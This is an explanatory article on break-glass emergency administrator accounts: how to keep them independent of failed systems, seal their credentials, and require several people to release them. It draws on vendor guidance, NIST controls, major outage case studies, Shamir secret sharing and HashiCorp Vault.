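# Emergency administrator accounts: keeping a way in during outages without losing track of who used it

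## What an emergency account is and what it is not

An emergency account is an administrator account that an organisation keeps unused until normal access fails. Most engineers call it a break-glass account. *Break glass access*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), traces the name to the glass a person breaks to pull a fire alarm. *Privileged Access Management* (2025), from GCSB, the signals intelligence agency that writes New Zealand's government security manual, lists "firecall" and "DRP" (disaster recovery planning) accounts as the same thing.

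### Signing in, being allowed, and being an administrator

A computer system makes two separate checks before it lets anyone do anything. Authentication checks who is connecting, and authorisation checks whether that person may do what they have requested. A payroll clerk who types the right password passes authentication, but if she then tries to delete the payroll database, the server refuses because she isn't authorised to do that. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues make the same distinction in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. The distinction matters for emergency accounts because an outage can break either check.

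A credential is anything that proves the right to sign in, such as a password, a certificate or a hardware security key. Thieves can easily copy passwords, so organisations add multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of a different kind, often a code on a phone. Larger organisations also run an identity provider, a service that checks who someone is and confirms it to the other systems, so that each system doesn't keep its own list of users. Engineers call this federation. Administrators can then add new staff and remove leavers in one place, and one log shows who signed in. However, a fault in the identity provider can shut people out of everything that depends on it.

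The holder of an administrator account can install software, delete data, change configurations and often read what ordinary users cannot. Organisations usually limit such rights by applying least privilege, which GCSB defines as cutting the rights of every user, account, application and device to the absolute minimum for routine, authorised work. The agency also says that organisations can have two or three times as many privileged accounts as employees, some of them unidentified. An emergency account fits poorly with least privilege because it holds extensive rights but is not used for routine work.

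Accounts also differ in how many people use them. A personal account belongs to one employee, so its log entries identify her. When several people hold the credential for a shared account, the log identifies only the account, and attribution (tying a logged action to the person who performed it) needs other evidence. GCSB tells agencies to prevent or minimise credential sharing, particularly for accounts such as "root" or "admin". In the same document, it tells them not to associate an emergency account with any individual user. Each instruction is reasonable by itself, but an organisation that follows both has one very powerful account that breaks its own rule on identification.

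### The definition

Google's engineers define a breakglass mechanism as one that "bypasses your authorization system completely". They have in mind a bad update that makes the authorisation system deny access to many people who should have it, so engineers must get round the system to repair it.

In its guidance for Entra ID, its cloud identity provider, Microsoft says emergency access accounts are for situations where "normal administrative accounts can't be used". Its examples include an identity provider whose host has gone down, a mobile network failure that stops administrators from receiving their sign-in codes, and the departure of the last person with full administrator rights.

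In Google's case, the system wrongly refuses an engineer who can prove who she is, whereas in most of Microsoft's cases the administrator cannot prove who he is. Microsoft's account holds the Global Administrator role permanently, so it passes the authorisation check rather than bypassing it. Microsoft recommends exempting the account from Conditional Access policies, which can block a sign-in or require, for example, an approved device. It still recommends strong authentication, with a hardware-backed passkey or a certificate of a different type from the one administrators use every day, so that one fault cannot disable both.

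A definition that covers both companies' cases has four parts. The account has administrator rights. Those rights are already in force, so no approval service has to grant them during the emergency. Its sign-in does not depend on the component whose failure it is meant to survive. Nobody uses it except in an emergency or a drill, a planned use to check that it works. The account can be shared or individual. Microsoft's standard form is a shared account with credentials in a safe, but the company also offers individual emergency accounts for each administrator, which promote accountability and can be used from remote locations.

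Not everyone agrees that an emergency account's rights must already be in force. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper from a company promoting its own access architecture, argue that a break-glass account should have no standing rights. Its holder would use it only to request high privileges, which several people would have to approve and which would expire automatically after a short period. They are right that standing rights give a thief everything at once, but their main example is weaker. They attribute a breach at Microsoft to an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", yet by their own earlier description it was an old test account that had gathered privileges over time and had not been set aside for emergencies. Their design is a controlled way to get temporary privileges, and it depends on an approval system that may itself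 have failed in the emergency.

### Neighbouring kinds of access

Temporary elevation, also called just-in-time access, gives extra rights for a limited time to a person signed in under their own name. It is the better tool whenever it works, because the log records who used the rights. Microsoft describes how it can fail. An organisation may make every administrator's role "eligible", meaning that its holder must activate it before use, and require approval for activation without naming any approvers. Approval then falls by default to administrators with an active role. There are none, so nobody can approve a request, and the organisation loses administrative access even though everyone can still sign in.

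AWS defines break glass as a quick way for a person without access to gain it in exceptional circumstances through an approved process, which is broad enough to include some temporary elevation. In one such arrangement that AWS documents, the organisation creates an emergency group in its identity provider and leaves it empty. If IAM Identity Center, the AWS sign-in service, fails, someone adds trusted people to the group, and they reach the emergency environment under their own names. This keeps attribution, but it does not work if the identity provider is down. For that case, AWS recommends separate emergency accounts, with at least two dedicated break-glass users who sign in without federation.

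In hospitals, "break the glass" refers to an override in an electronic record system rather than a separate emergency account. It lets a signed-in user get past an access refusal after giving a reason. According to the American Medical Association, the user enters additional authentication information and a specific business reason before opening a restricted chart, and designated staff track each access. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a system protecting genetic information, in which a screen warns clinicians that they are not authorised. They may continue if it is an emergency, knowing that they will have to justify it later. Because the clinician has already signed in under their own name, the system relaxes the authorisation rule for one record and logs the exception against one person.

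The phrase did not always mean this in medicine. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee of equipment makers' trade bodies, used it for emergency access when an operator cannot complete normal authentication or the authentication is not working. That is close to an emergency account. Readers of both literatures have to check which sense is meant, because evidence about overrides does not automatically apply to sealed accounts.

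A cloud provider's root account is easy to confuse with an emergency account because it can serve as one. AWS creates a root user with every new cloud account and gives it access to everything in that account. "Root" describes where an account comes from and how much it can do, while "emergency" describes when people use it. Amazon advises customers to create separate administrative users for everyday work and to sign in as root only for tasks that require it. For example, if the only administrator accidentally revokes their own permissions, the root user can restore them. A company that locks away its root credentials for such emergencies has an emergency account. Amazon still recommends having dedicated break-glass users as well, and it advises companies with many cloud accounts to remove root credentials from all but the central one. AWS documents that some tasks that used to need those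 credentials can now run in short privileged sessions started from the central account.

A local administrator account gives access to only one laptop or server. The machine checks the password, so the account works when the network is down. It is an emergency account for that machine if technicians seal its password and use it only when network sign-in fails. If they use it every week to install software, it is an ordinary privileged account. A local account cannot restore access to a cloud directory, which is why Microsoft wants emergency access for on-premises systems and for cloud services to be separate and independent.

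### Two meanings in the NIST catalogue

NIST, the US standards agency, uses "emergency account" to mean almost the opposite in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that US federal agencies work from. Under its account management control, AC-2, an emergency account is one that an organisation creates quickly during a crisis for short-term use, and the organisation may skip the normal approvals. An optional extension, AC-2(2), has the system remove or disable the account automatically after a set period. STIG Viewer (2021), a site that republishes US defence configuration rules, adds that these accounts are normally for vendors or system maintainers.

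NIST warns against confusing emergency accounts with "infrequently used accounts", which include local logon accounts for use when network resources are unavailable. NIST says these may also be called accounts of last resort. Break-glass accounts are infrequently used accounts in this sense, so they remain available and have no automatic disabling or removal date.

An administrator who applies AC-2(2) to what Microsoft's guide calls an "emergency access account" will set the organisation's last way in to be disabled or removed automatically after a fixed period. AC-2(3) poses a less obvious risk. It calls for disabling accounts that have been inactive for a set period or are no longer associated with an individual, and a properly kept shared break-glass account can appear to meet both conditions. NIST's commentary exempts accounts of last resort, but a clean-up script that implements only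 the rule will miss the exemption. Microsoft says the device or credential must not expire or be subject to automated clean-up for lack of use. Even for crisis accounts, the text on STIG Viewer warns that automatic disabling may make maintenance impossible during the emergency. NIST's minor release of August 2025 left the text of AC-2 and AC-3 unchanged.

Control AC-3(10) covers the "audited override of access control mechanisms". An organisation defines in advance the conditions under which certain roles may override an automated refusal, and the system records each use. NIST gives threats to human life and to critical missions as reasons for allowing an override. The control depends on a working system that can identify a person's role and write an audit record, and NIST cross-references it to its non-repudiation control, which concerns binding actions to identities. AC-3(10) fits the hospital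 button well, and could also fit Google's mechanism when the authorisation service is misbehaving but sign-in still works. It does not describe an account meant to work when nobody's ordinary identity can be confirmed, so an auditor who accepts it as covering a break-glass account is applying the wrong control.

### Three cases at the edge

An engineer on call at three in the morning requests extra rights for an hour and, with no colleague awake, approves the request herself. This is temporary elevation with a defective approval rule, not use of an emergency account. She is signed in under her own name, the authorisation system has evaluated and granted her request, and the process stops working if the identity provider does. It shares one risk with an emergency account, which is that one person can act alone. Locking her credentials in a safe would not help. For approvals given under social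 pressure, Barrett and colleagues propose that someone independent audit all or a sample of them afterwards, which would suit this case too.

A finance manager might sign in as the AWS root user every month to deal with the bill. The root account has all the power of an emergency account and would probably work in an outage, but it fails the definition because it has a routine use. This matters because Microsoft's monitoring of emergency accounts relies on every sign-in being a drill, an emergency or misuse, and a monthly billing sign-in is none of these. Much of the billing work can move to ordinary named accounts once the root user has given them access to the billing console. AWS still reserves some billing tasks for root, so a company may be unable to eliminate routine use. It would then do better to treat root as a rarely used working account and keep separate break-glass users that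 have no routine use.

A disk recovery key is the long code that unlocks an encrypted disk when the normal method fails. Like an emergency account, it stays unused until then, but it is not an account. The disk opens for anyone who types the code, with no user name or role, and the key gives access only to the data on that disk. Its use is also harder to trace to a person. An emergency account leaves a log entry, even if the entry doesn't identify who logged in, but unlocking a disk may leave no entry in a central log. The only evidence may be the record of who took the key out of storage. An organisation should seal a recovery key as carefully as the credentials for an emergency account.

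### Why the outage removes the names too

An emergency account has to work when the normal controls do not, but those controls also identify who is signing in. The identity provider supplies the name in the log, and the phone that receives the code belongs to one employee. A rule requiring an approved device limits sign-in to a known machine, and an approval step adds a colleague who can later say who asked and why. The emergency account must work without any control whose loss it is meant to survive, so if it is shared, its log entries show an account that belongs to no one person. Microsoft has reviewers examine the logs after each use to determine what "the individual with the emergency access account" did, but with a shared credential they cannot identify that individual from the sign-in log alone.

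When an account is shared, the name of the person who used it has to come from outside the system, for example from a record of who opened the safe. Identifying the person still doesn't show what they did. An administrator in an emergency usually opens an interactive session and types commands freely. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log of the session's opening does not meaningfully show what happened inside it, and that a knowledgeable insider can trivially defeat many of the tools that record such sessions.

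## Staying independent of what has failed

An emergency account is worth its risks only if it works when the normal sign-in does not, and that depends largely on what the two share. Suppose an organisation's normal administrator sign-in is down for one hour in every thousand, and its emergency account is unavailable equally often for unrelated reasons. Both would then be down together for about one hour in a million. If both also rely on the office internet connection, which is down for one hour in ten thousand, they fail together about a hundred times more often. Improving the rest of either route barely helps, so the organisation has to find and remove the shared dependency.

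### Tracing the lock-outs

Microsoft lists five situations in which administrators may be locked out of Entra ID, and each stems from a dependency they may not have known about.

A federated sign-in depends on the organisation's own identity provider and the network in front of it, so it can fail while Entra is running normally.

Two sign-in methods can fail together if both depend on the same network. In Microsoft's example, an administrator has registered phone calls and text messages as second factors, and a mobile network outage disables both. Microsoft also says that a mobile network outage can take federation down.

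Entra blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator account, but it cannot stop someone from deleting or disabling that account in the company's on-premises directory. Either step may make the account unrecoverable. A clerk who correctly closes a departing employee's account could therefore lock the whole organisation out.

The deadlock in which nobody is left to approve a role activation is a circular dependency. A milder version can occur even when an organisation has named approvers. A request lapses if they don't respond within 24 hours, and that window can't be changed, according to the Microsoft text reproduced by Entra Diff, a site that tracks edits to the company's documentation. If an organisation's only two approvers are on the same long flight, nobody may be able to approve a request that day.

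Microsoft's remaining case is a natural disaster, which can take out phones and other networks together simply because they are in the same place.

### Outages that took the repair tools too

Google's password manager failed on 27 September 2012, after the company's transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the WiFi password on the commuter buses had changed. So many people looked up the new password that they overloaded the password manager, which engineers had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The main copy stopped responding, traffic moved to the second copy, and that failed in the same way. O'Reilly's *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the opening chapter of the Google book to which Barrett and colleagues contributed, describes the incident in full.

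The on-call engineer in New York tried to restart the service without knowing that this required a smart card. Google kept the cards in safes in several offices around the world, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Someone in California had memorised the combination of the safe there, but the card from it produced an error message. The Australians then spent an hour opening their safe with a power drill, and their card produced the same error. After another hour, the team realised that the card was in the reader the wrong way round, although the reader was showing a green light.

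Google had spread its cards across continents, which protects against a fire in one building. But it had kept the combination to at least one safe in the service that the cards were meant to restart, and the quickest workaround was to rely on one employee's memory. The service had run for five years without an outage, so the on-call engineer had no experience of its failures.

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 was far larger. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the company's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. A bug in an auditing tool had let the command through. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, could no longer reach the data centres and automatically withdrew from the internet. That broke many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages. Facebook reported the next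 day that "our primary and out-of-band network access was down". An out-of-band network is a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails. Facebook did not explain why this network failed too.

Facebook's engineers had to go to the data centres in person. The buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, so activating the secure access procedures took extra time. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* repeats news reports that engineers could not get in at all, whereas Facebook described a delay. The outage began shortly before noon US Eastern Time and ended that evening.

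Administrators can also lose access while their sign-in works. In December 2024 OpenAI's services went down for about four hours after the company deployed a monitoring service that overloaded its Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines, and administrators send it instructions through its control plane. The engineers needed the control plane to make the repair, but it was too overloaded to respond. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) draws the comparison with Facebook. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no mechanism to ensure access under such load and promised to build break-glass mechanisms. An emergency account alone would not have solved this, however independent its credentials, because its requests would have gone to the same overloaded control plane, and the engineers needed capacity that ordinary traffic could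 not use up.

On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed the software that routes traffic at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how the failure spread to sign-in. Most people could not authenticate through Access, Cloudflare's sign-in product, from the start of the incident until 13:05 UTC, when engineers made Access and the storage service it depends on bypass the current version of the routing software. Anyone already signed in was unaffected. Cloudflare's customer dashboard was mostly working, but most customers could not log in to it because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, which was down. The dashboard became hard to reach again between 14:40 and 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it. An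 emergency route may therefore have to stay open for some time after the original fault is fixed.

The outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. Cloudflare (2025) promised "streamlined break glass capabilities" the same day. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that in both incidents its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies had slowed them down in some cases. (Cloudflare uses "break glass" for procedures that let certain people raise their privileges in an emergency, which is closer to temporary elevation than to a sealed account.)

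Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, describes the finished work. The company protects its infrastructure with its own products, so a network-wide outage could remove the routes its engineers needed to repair it. Before the project, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. Cloudflare audited the tools its engineers need to see, debug and change its systems, and built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using them. This is good evidence that people can follow the procedure, though a planned exercise is easier than an unexpected outage.

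### Building a separate path

Microsoft bases its rules for Entra on its list of lock-outs. An organisation should have at least two emergency accounts, and they should be cloud-only, meaning that they exist only in Entra. They should use the onmicrosoft.com domain that Microsoft supplies and should not be federated with, or copied from, an on-premises directory. An outage at a federated identity provider then cannot block sign-in, and nobody can disable the accounts by cleaning up the on-premises directory.

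Microsoft recommends that an emergency account use a different sign-in method from the one administrators normally use. If they usually approve sign-ins in a phone app, the emergency account could use a hardware key. Microsoft also warns against connecting the account to any employee's own phone. If an organisation registers a device for the account, every administrator who might need the device must be able to reach it, and the device should have two network paths that cannot fail for the same reason, such as office WiFi and a mobile carrier.

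An organisation's own Conditional Access policies can also lock out its administrators. Someone who means to block one country but accidentally selects all of them locks out everybody, including whoever could correct the mistake. To guard against this kind of misconfiguration, Microsoft suggests putting emergency accounts in a dedicated group and excluding that group from every policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Policies in report-only mode, which record what they would have done without blocking anyone, need no exclusion. Anyone adding a policy could forget to exclude the group, so the exclusion needs checking for as long as the organisation keeps writing policies.

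None of this helps if Entra itself is down, because the emergency accounts are inside it. Each account is independent of only some failures, and an organisation should write down which ones. Microsoft also wants staff to use emergency accounts only from a designated secure workstation, which can reintroduce a dependency. If the workstation checks its users against the company directory, a directory failure keeps the administrator from reaching the sign-in page.

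### Mandatory multi-factor sign-in

For years many organisations gave their emergency account a very long password and no second proof of identity, because a second proof was one more thing that could fail. Microsoft no longer allows this for administration. It began requiring multi-factor sign-in for the Azure portal and the Entra and Intune admin centres in October 2024, and began extending the requirement to other ways of managing Azure resources in October 2025. The *Azure Mandatory MFA Planning Guide* applies the requirement to command-line tools and, explicitly, to break-glass accounts. According to AdminDroid, a vendor of Microsoft 365 software, the Microsoft 365 admin centre has blocked sign-ins without a second proof since 9 February 2026.

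Administrators found this confusing, because Microsoft was also advising them to exclude emergency accounts from their policies. ChristopherHerms-9443 (2024), in *MFA required vs. break glass account*, asked on Microsoft's forum what to do with an account that is not supposed to be connected to any person. The reply recommended a hardware key. Alex Rourke, another administrator in the thread, worked out that the two instructions are compatible, because excluding an account exempts it only from the organisation's own policies, and Microsoft's mandatory requirement still applies. The exclusion still protects the account from mistakes in the organisation's policies.

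A hardware key meets the requirement without a phone. During registration, the key creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps the private one and gives Entra the public one. At sign-in, Entra sends a random challenge. The user unlocks the key, usually with a PIN, and touches it to sign the challenge with the private number. Entra checks the signature against the public number. Having the key and knowing the PIN are two different proofs, and signing in requires only the key, a computer and a connection to Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed that organisations that already had such keys did not need to change anything.

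Certificates also satisfy the rule, and Microsoft offers them as an option to organisations that already run the infrastructure for issuing them. They suit emergency accounts less well because they normally expire, so someone has to remember to renew them, and Microsoft's guidance is that an emergency credential must not expire.

Rourke's organisation kept several hardware keys, with a long passphrase as a fallback, and tested both every 90 days. That was sensible in October 2024, when the passphrase alone still opened the admin portals for him. Once Microsoft enforces the requirement on an organisation, a passphrase alone no longer opens those portals, so the fallback is a second key.

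### What replaces the lost controls

The controls that an emergency account skips identify who is signing in and keep intruders out. An account exempt from all of them would be very reliable, but it would also be very easy for a thief to use.

Google replaces the missing controls with physical ones. Its normal zero trust networking gives users no extra access for being on the office network. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the emergency route around this system work only from "panic rooms", which are specific locations with additional physical access controls. They acknowledge the irony of trusting a network location as the fallback for a policy of distrusting it. The trade makes sense because a locked room works without the identity provider and a remote attacker cannot walk into it. The room protects much less against an insider who is allowed to enter.

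Microsoft's safes and designated workstations work on the same principle, and how an organisation seals the keys matters as much as the account's settings. But physical controls have dependencies too. O'Reilly contrasts electronic locks that stay open when the power fails, so that people can get out, with locks that stay shut to keep intruders out. In a power cut, the first kind leaves a panic room unguarded and the second may make it unreachable. A mechanical lock with its key kept on site avoids the problem.

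Strict security can also slow recovery. Facebook concluded that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable for a company under constant attack whose outage mainly lost it money and inconvenienced people, but a hospital could reasonably decide differently. Security consultants interviewed by Communications of the ACM thought the main fault arose before recovery began. Fred Cohen argued that no single act should have had such consequences and that the network lacked redundancy. If he is right, Facebook could have made recovery quicker without making its buildings easier to enter.

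Google and Cloudflare differ somewhat on who should have emergency access. Barrett and colleagues want it highly restricted, generally to the team responsible for keeping services running. Cloudflare had restricted it to a handful of people and decided that this was too few. The two positions are fairly close, since a whole operations team is already much larger than a handful. The 2012 outage also shows the danger of a group so small that everything depends on who is awake and what they remember. Still, each additional person could misuse the access, and Cloudflare has not published how it limits that risk.

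Atlassian, which makes workplace software, chose to rely on emergency routes as little as possible. It considered special fixes and instructions for disasters but decided to change its architecture so that it could recover the whole platform from nothing. It prioritised hard dependencies, which block recovery, over soft ones, which only slow it down. This remedy is more thorough, but few organisations can rebuild their architecture before the next outage, and some will still want an emergency account afterwards in case the analysis missed something.

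### A dependency table for one organisation

A hypothetical haulage firm has 700 staff and offices in Leeds and Rotterdam. Its administrators sign in to Entra through a directory server in Leeds, confirm on their phones and ask a colleague to approve their administrator rights. For emergencies, the firm has created a cloud-only account with a hardware key, excluded the account from its sign-in policies and locked the key in a safe in Leeds. Someone then lists everything that the normal and emergency sign-in routes each need.

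| Component | Normal administration | First emergency plan | Revised emergency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds directory server | Checks every password | Unlocks the secure workstation | Workstation has its own local account |
| Administrators' phones | Confirm each sign-in | Not needed | Not needed; the key and its PIN are the two proofs |
| Sign-in policies | Restrict devices and locations | Do not apply | Do not apply; the workstation is in a locked room |
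| Colleague's approval | Needed to activate rights | Not needed | Not needed; opening the safe takes two people |
| Online password manager | Holds other passwords | Holds the safe's combination | Not needed; named staff in each office hold the combination |
| Door badge system | Not needed when working from home | Opens the room with the safe | Duty manager has a mechanical key |
| Leeds internet connection | Needed in the office | Needed | Mobile router in Leeds; second key, safe and workstation in Rotterdam |
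| Microsoft Entra | Needed | Needed | Needed; local accounts cover on-premises servers only |

The first plan follows Microsoft's rules for the account itself, but it could still fail when the directory server does, because the workstation needs that server directly. If the password manager and the badge system also check staff against it, the same fault stops the administrator from opening the door, looking up the combination and logging in to the workstation. The account's settings don't show these dependencies, so the firm has to trace every step an administrator would take, from leaving home at night to entering the first command.

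The last row remains a shared dependency that the firm may have to accept, but the firm should avoid buying a backup that secretly relies on the same supplier. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quotes advice to keep monitoring for single-vendor dependency, which can return whenever a supplier changes its arrangements.

### Drills

Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and also after a change in IT staff or in the organisation's Entra subscriptions. Staff should first warn the people who monitor security, then check the list of authorised users, sign in, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alerts fire. They should also check that nobody has registered a personal phone to the account, because that would bring back the dependency the account was built to avoid.

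Signing in on an ordinary day proves that the key works and the exclusions are in place. It is weak evidence that the account is independent of other systems, because everything that might fail is running. Facebook regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, and credited those exercises with helping it restore power-hungry systems safely in 2021, but it had never simulated the loss of its backbone. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers switched off a rule using a procedure they had used many times, but never on that type of rule.

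The haulage firm should therefore disconnect the workstation from the directory server before its drill starts, turn off the badge reader and have everyone leave their phones in a drawer. It should also give the job to someone who did not write the instructions, since the Google engineers lost an hour because a card was upside down.

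## Sealing credentials and requiring several people to release them

An emergency account skips the normal controls, so anyone who holds its credential can use it. Its security therefore depends mostly on where the organisation keeps the credential and how many people must agree to release it.

### What goes into the safe

Organisations seal passwords, hardware keys, smart cards and shares of a divided secret. The choice matters because only some of these can be copied.

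Anyone who sees a password can copy it. A custodian could open the envelope, photograph the page, reseal it in a fresh envelope and sign in from home months later, and somebody counting the envelopes in the safe would find nothing wrong. An organisation cannot take back a password once someone has seen it, so it has to replace the password after every opening.

A hardware key is designed never to release its private number, so a borrower can sign in only while holding the key, and a theft is noticeable because the key is missing from its bag. Once the borrower returns the key, they can't sign in with it again, though anything they set up while signed in remains. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices, so the organisation has to choose the kind that stays on one physical key. A well-equipped laboratory may also be able to extract the number from some models, given enough time with the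 key.

The drawback of a hardware key is that if the custodian is in Rotterdam and the engineer is in Leeds, somebody has to travel, whereas the custodian could dictate a password over the phone. Keys also break and get lost, so an organisation should register at least two for each account and seal them separately.

The other method Microsoft accepts is a certificate, whose safety depends on where its private key is stored. On a smart card, the private key behaves much like a hardware key, but in a file on a memory stick it can be copied as easily as a password. Most organisations will still have some passwords to seal, for local administrator accounts and older network equipment, and disk recovery keys can be copied just as easily.

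### Sealing, step by step

A careful sealing takes two people about half an hour.

1. They create the credential on the secure workstation, sign in with it once to check that it works, and sign out.
2. They wrap it in something opaque, because a strong torch can show print through an ordinary envelope.
3. They put the package in a tamper-evident bag, which has a printed serial number and an adhesive that shows marks when somebody peels it open.
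4. They label the bag with the account's name and the emergencies it is for, and leave the PIN and the safe's combination off the label.
5. They write the serial number in the custody record, both sign the entry, and keep a copy of the record somewhere other than the safe.
6. They lock the bag in the safe, then repeat the process with another credential for a safe in a different place.

A tamper-evident bag can show that someone has opened it, but only if a person inspects it, and it doesn't stop anyone from opening it. An insider can reseal the credential in a new bag of the same model, but the new bag will have a different serial number. The serial number reveals the swap only if the inspector compares it with a record the insider couldn't alter.

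Microsoft asks for fireproof safes in secure, separate locations, so that one fire or one locked building doesn't remove every way in. The fire rating matters because a safe that protects paper can still get hot enough inside to ruin electronics. Microsoft also asks organisations to change the combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves. It does not require two people to open the safe, so an organisation that follows its guidance exactly could have several administrators who can each take the key out alone.

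Somebody also has to keep a list of custodians, showing which site each one covers, what each one can open and at least two ways to reach them. The intranet may be unreachable during an outage, so each safe needs a printed copy of the list nearby. It helps if the custodians are not the administrators who will sign in. A custodian who never uses the account has less reason to release the credential for convenience, and her entry in the custody record gives a second person's account of who took it.

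### Three ways to need more than one person

A safe can have two combination locks, with a different person knowing each combination. Both people must then be present to open it, and the locks work without any software or network. Once the safe is open, one of them could leave with the credential, so both should stay until the session is over.

An organisation can instead split the two proofs required for sign-in between teams. The operations team might keep the hardware key and the security team its PIN, each in its own safe. Neither team can sign in alone, and the safes can be in different cities because someone can read out the PIN over the phone. But the operations team then has both the key and the PIN. A security officer can preserve the division for longer by typing the PIN in person. Otherwise, someone has to change the PIN afterwards. Hardware keys also lock after a few wrong PINs,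 so anyone with physical access to the key can disable it, which is another reason to have a second one.

Secret sharing divides a secret mathematically into shares and lets any sufficiently large group of shareholders rebuild it. It works for passwords, PINs, combinations and encryption keys because they are information, but not for hardware keys. Cutting a sixteen-character password in half works less well, because each custodian has only eight characters left to guess and nobody can sign in if either custodian is away.

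### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. For a quorum of two, the secret is the value of a straight line at x = 0, and each custodian receives a different point on the line. It takes two points to determine the line, so no custodian can recover the secret alone.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder. The modulus has to be a prime number larger than any possible secret. The organiser picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, and here it happens to be 5, so the line is f(x) = 11 + 5x. The shares are:

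- Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 16.
- Custodian 2 gets f(2) = 21, which leaves 4.
- Custodian 3 gets f(3) = 26, which leaves 9.

The organiser then destroys her notes.

Later custodians 1 and 3 come in with their points, (1, 16) and (3, 9). Between them the line changes by 9 − 16 = −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. It makes that change over two steps, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Going back one step from custodian 1's point gives 16 − 5 = 11, the secret. (An odd difference causes no trouble. Since 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, multiplying by 9 does the job of dividing by 2.)

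Custodian 1 learns nothing from her own share. A secret of 0 with a slope of 16 would put the line through her point, and so would a secret of 16 with a slope of 0. Every possible secret has exactly one slope that fits, and the organiser chose the slope at random, so all seventeen secrets are as likely as they were before. This depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, with slopes of zero or more, custodian 1 would know that the secret was no larger than 16, and custodian 2 would also learn something about it. Larger quorums use curves instead of lines. For example, a quorum of three needs a formula with an x² term, because three points determine a parabola.

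One practical weakness of the scheme is that it can't tell a true share from a false one. If custodian 3 mistypes her 9 as a 10, the same calculation gives a slope of 14 and a secret of 2, with no sign of an error. Adding custodian 2's share would reveal a problem, because 16, 4 and 10 don't lie on one line, but it wouldn't show whose share was wrong. Cryptographers have since developed verifiable versions that check each share.

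The other weakness is that the whole secret has to exist in one place twice, when the organiser divides it and when the custodians rebuild it. Whoever controls the machine at either moment can keep a copy. Threshold cryptography avoids this for some uses, because the custodians' devices jointly produce a signature without ever assembling the key. A password that somebody has to type into a login page must still be assembled in full.

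### How Vault issues a root token

A secrets manager is a server that stores passwords and keys and gives them to authorised people and programs. HashiCorp Vault is a widely used one. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, Vault starts in a sealed state in which it can find its data but can't decrypt it. One key encrypts the data, a root key encrypts that key, and an unseal key encrypts the root key. Vault uses its built-in version of Shamir's scheme to divide the unseal key among custodians.

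HashiCorp's *operator init* lists Vault's defaults as five shares, any three of which are needed to unseal the server. The person setting up the server can have Vault encrypt each share to its holder's public key, so that they never see the other holders' shares in readable form. Custodians enter their shares one at a time, in any order, from separate machines. One person with root privileges can lock the server again, which is useful during a break-in.

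A restart seals a Vault server again, and a quorum has to unseal each server separately. A power cut that restarts all of them therefore requires three custodians in the middle of an emergency. To avoid this, HashiCorp offers automatic unsealing, in which a trusted device or cloud service decrypts the root key at startup. The custodians then hold recovery keys, which authorise sensitive operations but do not decrypt anything. HashiCorp warns in an older version of its documentation that recovery keys cannot unseal Vault if the automatic mechanism isn't working. Vault could then stay sealed until the cloud service came back, even with all five custodians present.

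The emergency credential in Vault is the root token, which permits every operation. HashiCorp advises revoking it once administrators have another way to sign in, so there is normally no root token to steal. HashiCorp's *Regenerate a Vault root token* describes how a quorum creates a new one when needed. One person starts the operation and receives from Vault a one-time password and a nonce, which is a unique label for this attempt. That person sends the nonce to the custodians, who each enter it with their share. When enough shares have arrived, Vault gives an encoded token to whoever entered the last one. Decoding it with the one-time password produces a working token.

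This usefully divides access if the organisation pays attention to who enters the last share. When the starter and the last custodian are different people, the starter has the password and the custodian has the encoded token, so neither can use Vault as root alone. If the starter is also a custodian and enters her share last, she ends up with both. In either case, somebody eventually holds a complete token and can use it without the others, so the quorum controls the token's release but not its use.

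Until 2026, anyone who could reach a Vault server over the network could start this operation without signing in, though finishing it required valid key shares. HashiCorp's April security bulletin, *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026), explains that because Vault allows only one such operation at a time, an outsider could block the real custodians indefinitely by repeatedly starting or cancelling attempts. According to HashiCorp's *Important changes*, custodians have needed a valid Vault token as well as their shares since version 2.0.0.

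The fix blocks the attack but brings back a circular dependency. An organisation may need a root token because its identity provider is down and nobody can sign in to Vault, but it now has to sign in to Vault to get one. HashiCorp provides a setting, enable_unauthenticated_access, that restores the old behaviour. An organisation could turn it on and restrict which machines can reach the server, or seal a token alongside the shares and check in each drill that the token still works. Either option is reasonable, but upgrading without one is a mistake because the problem will appear only during an outage.

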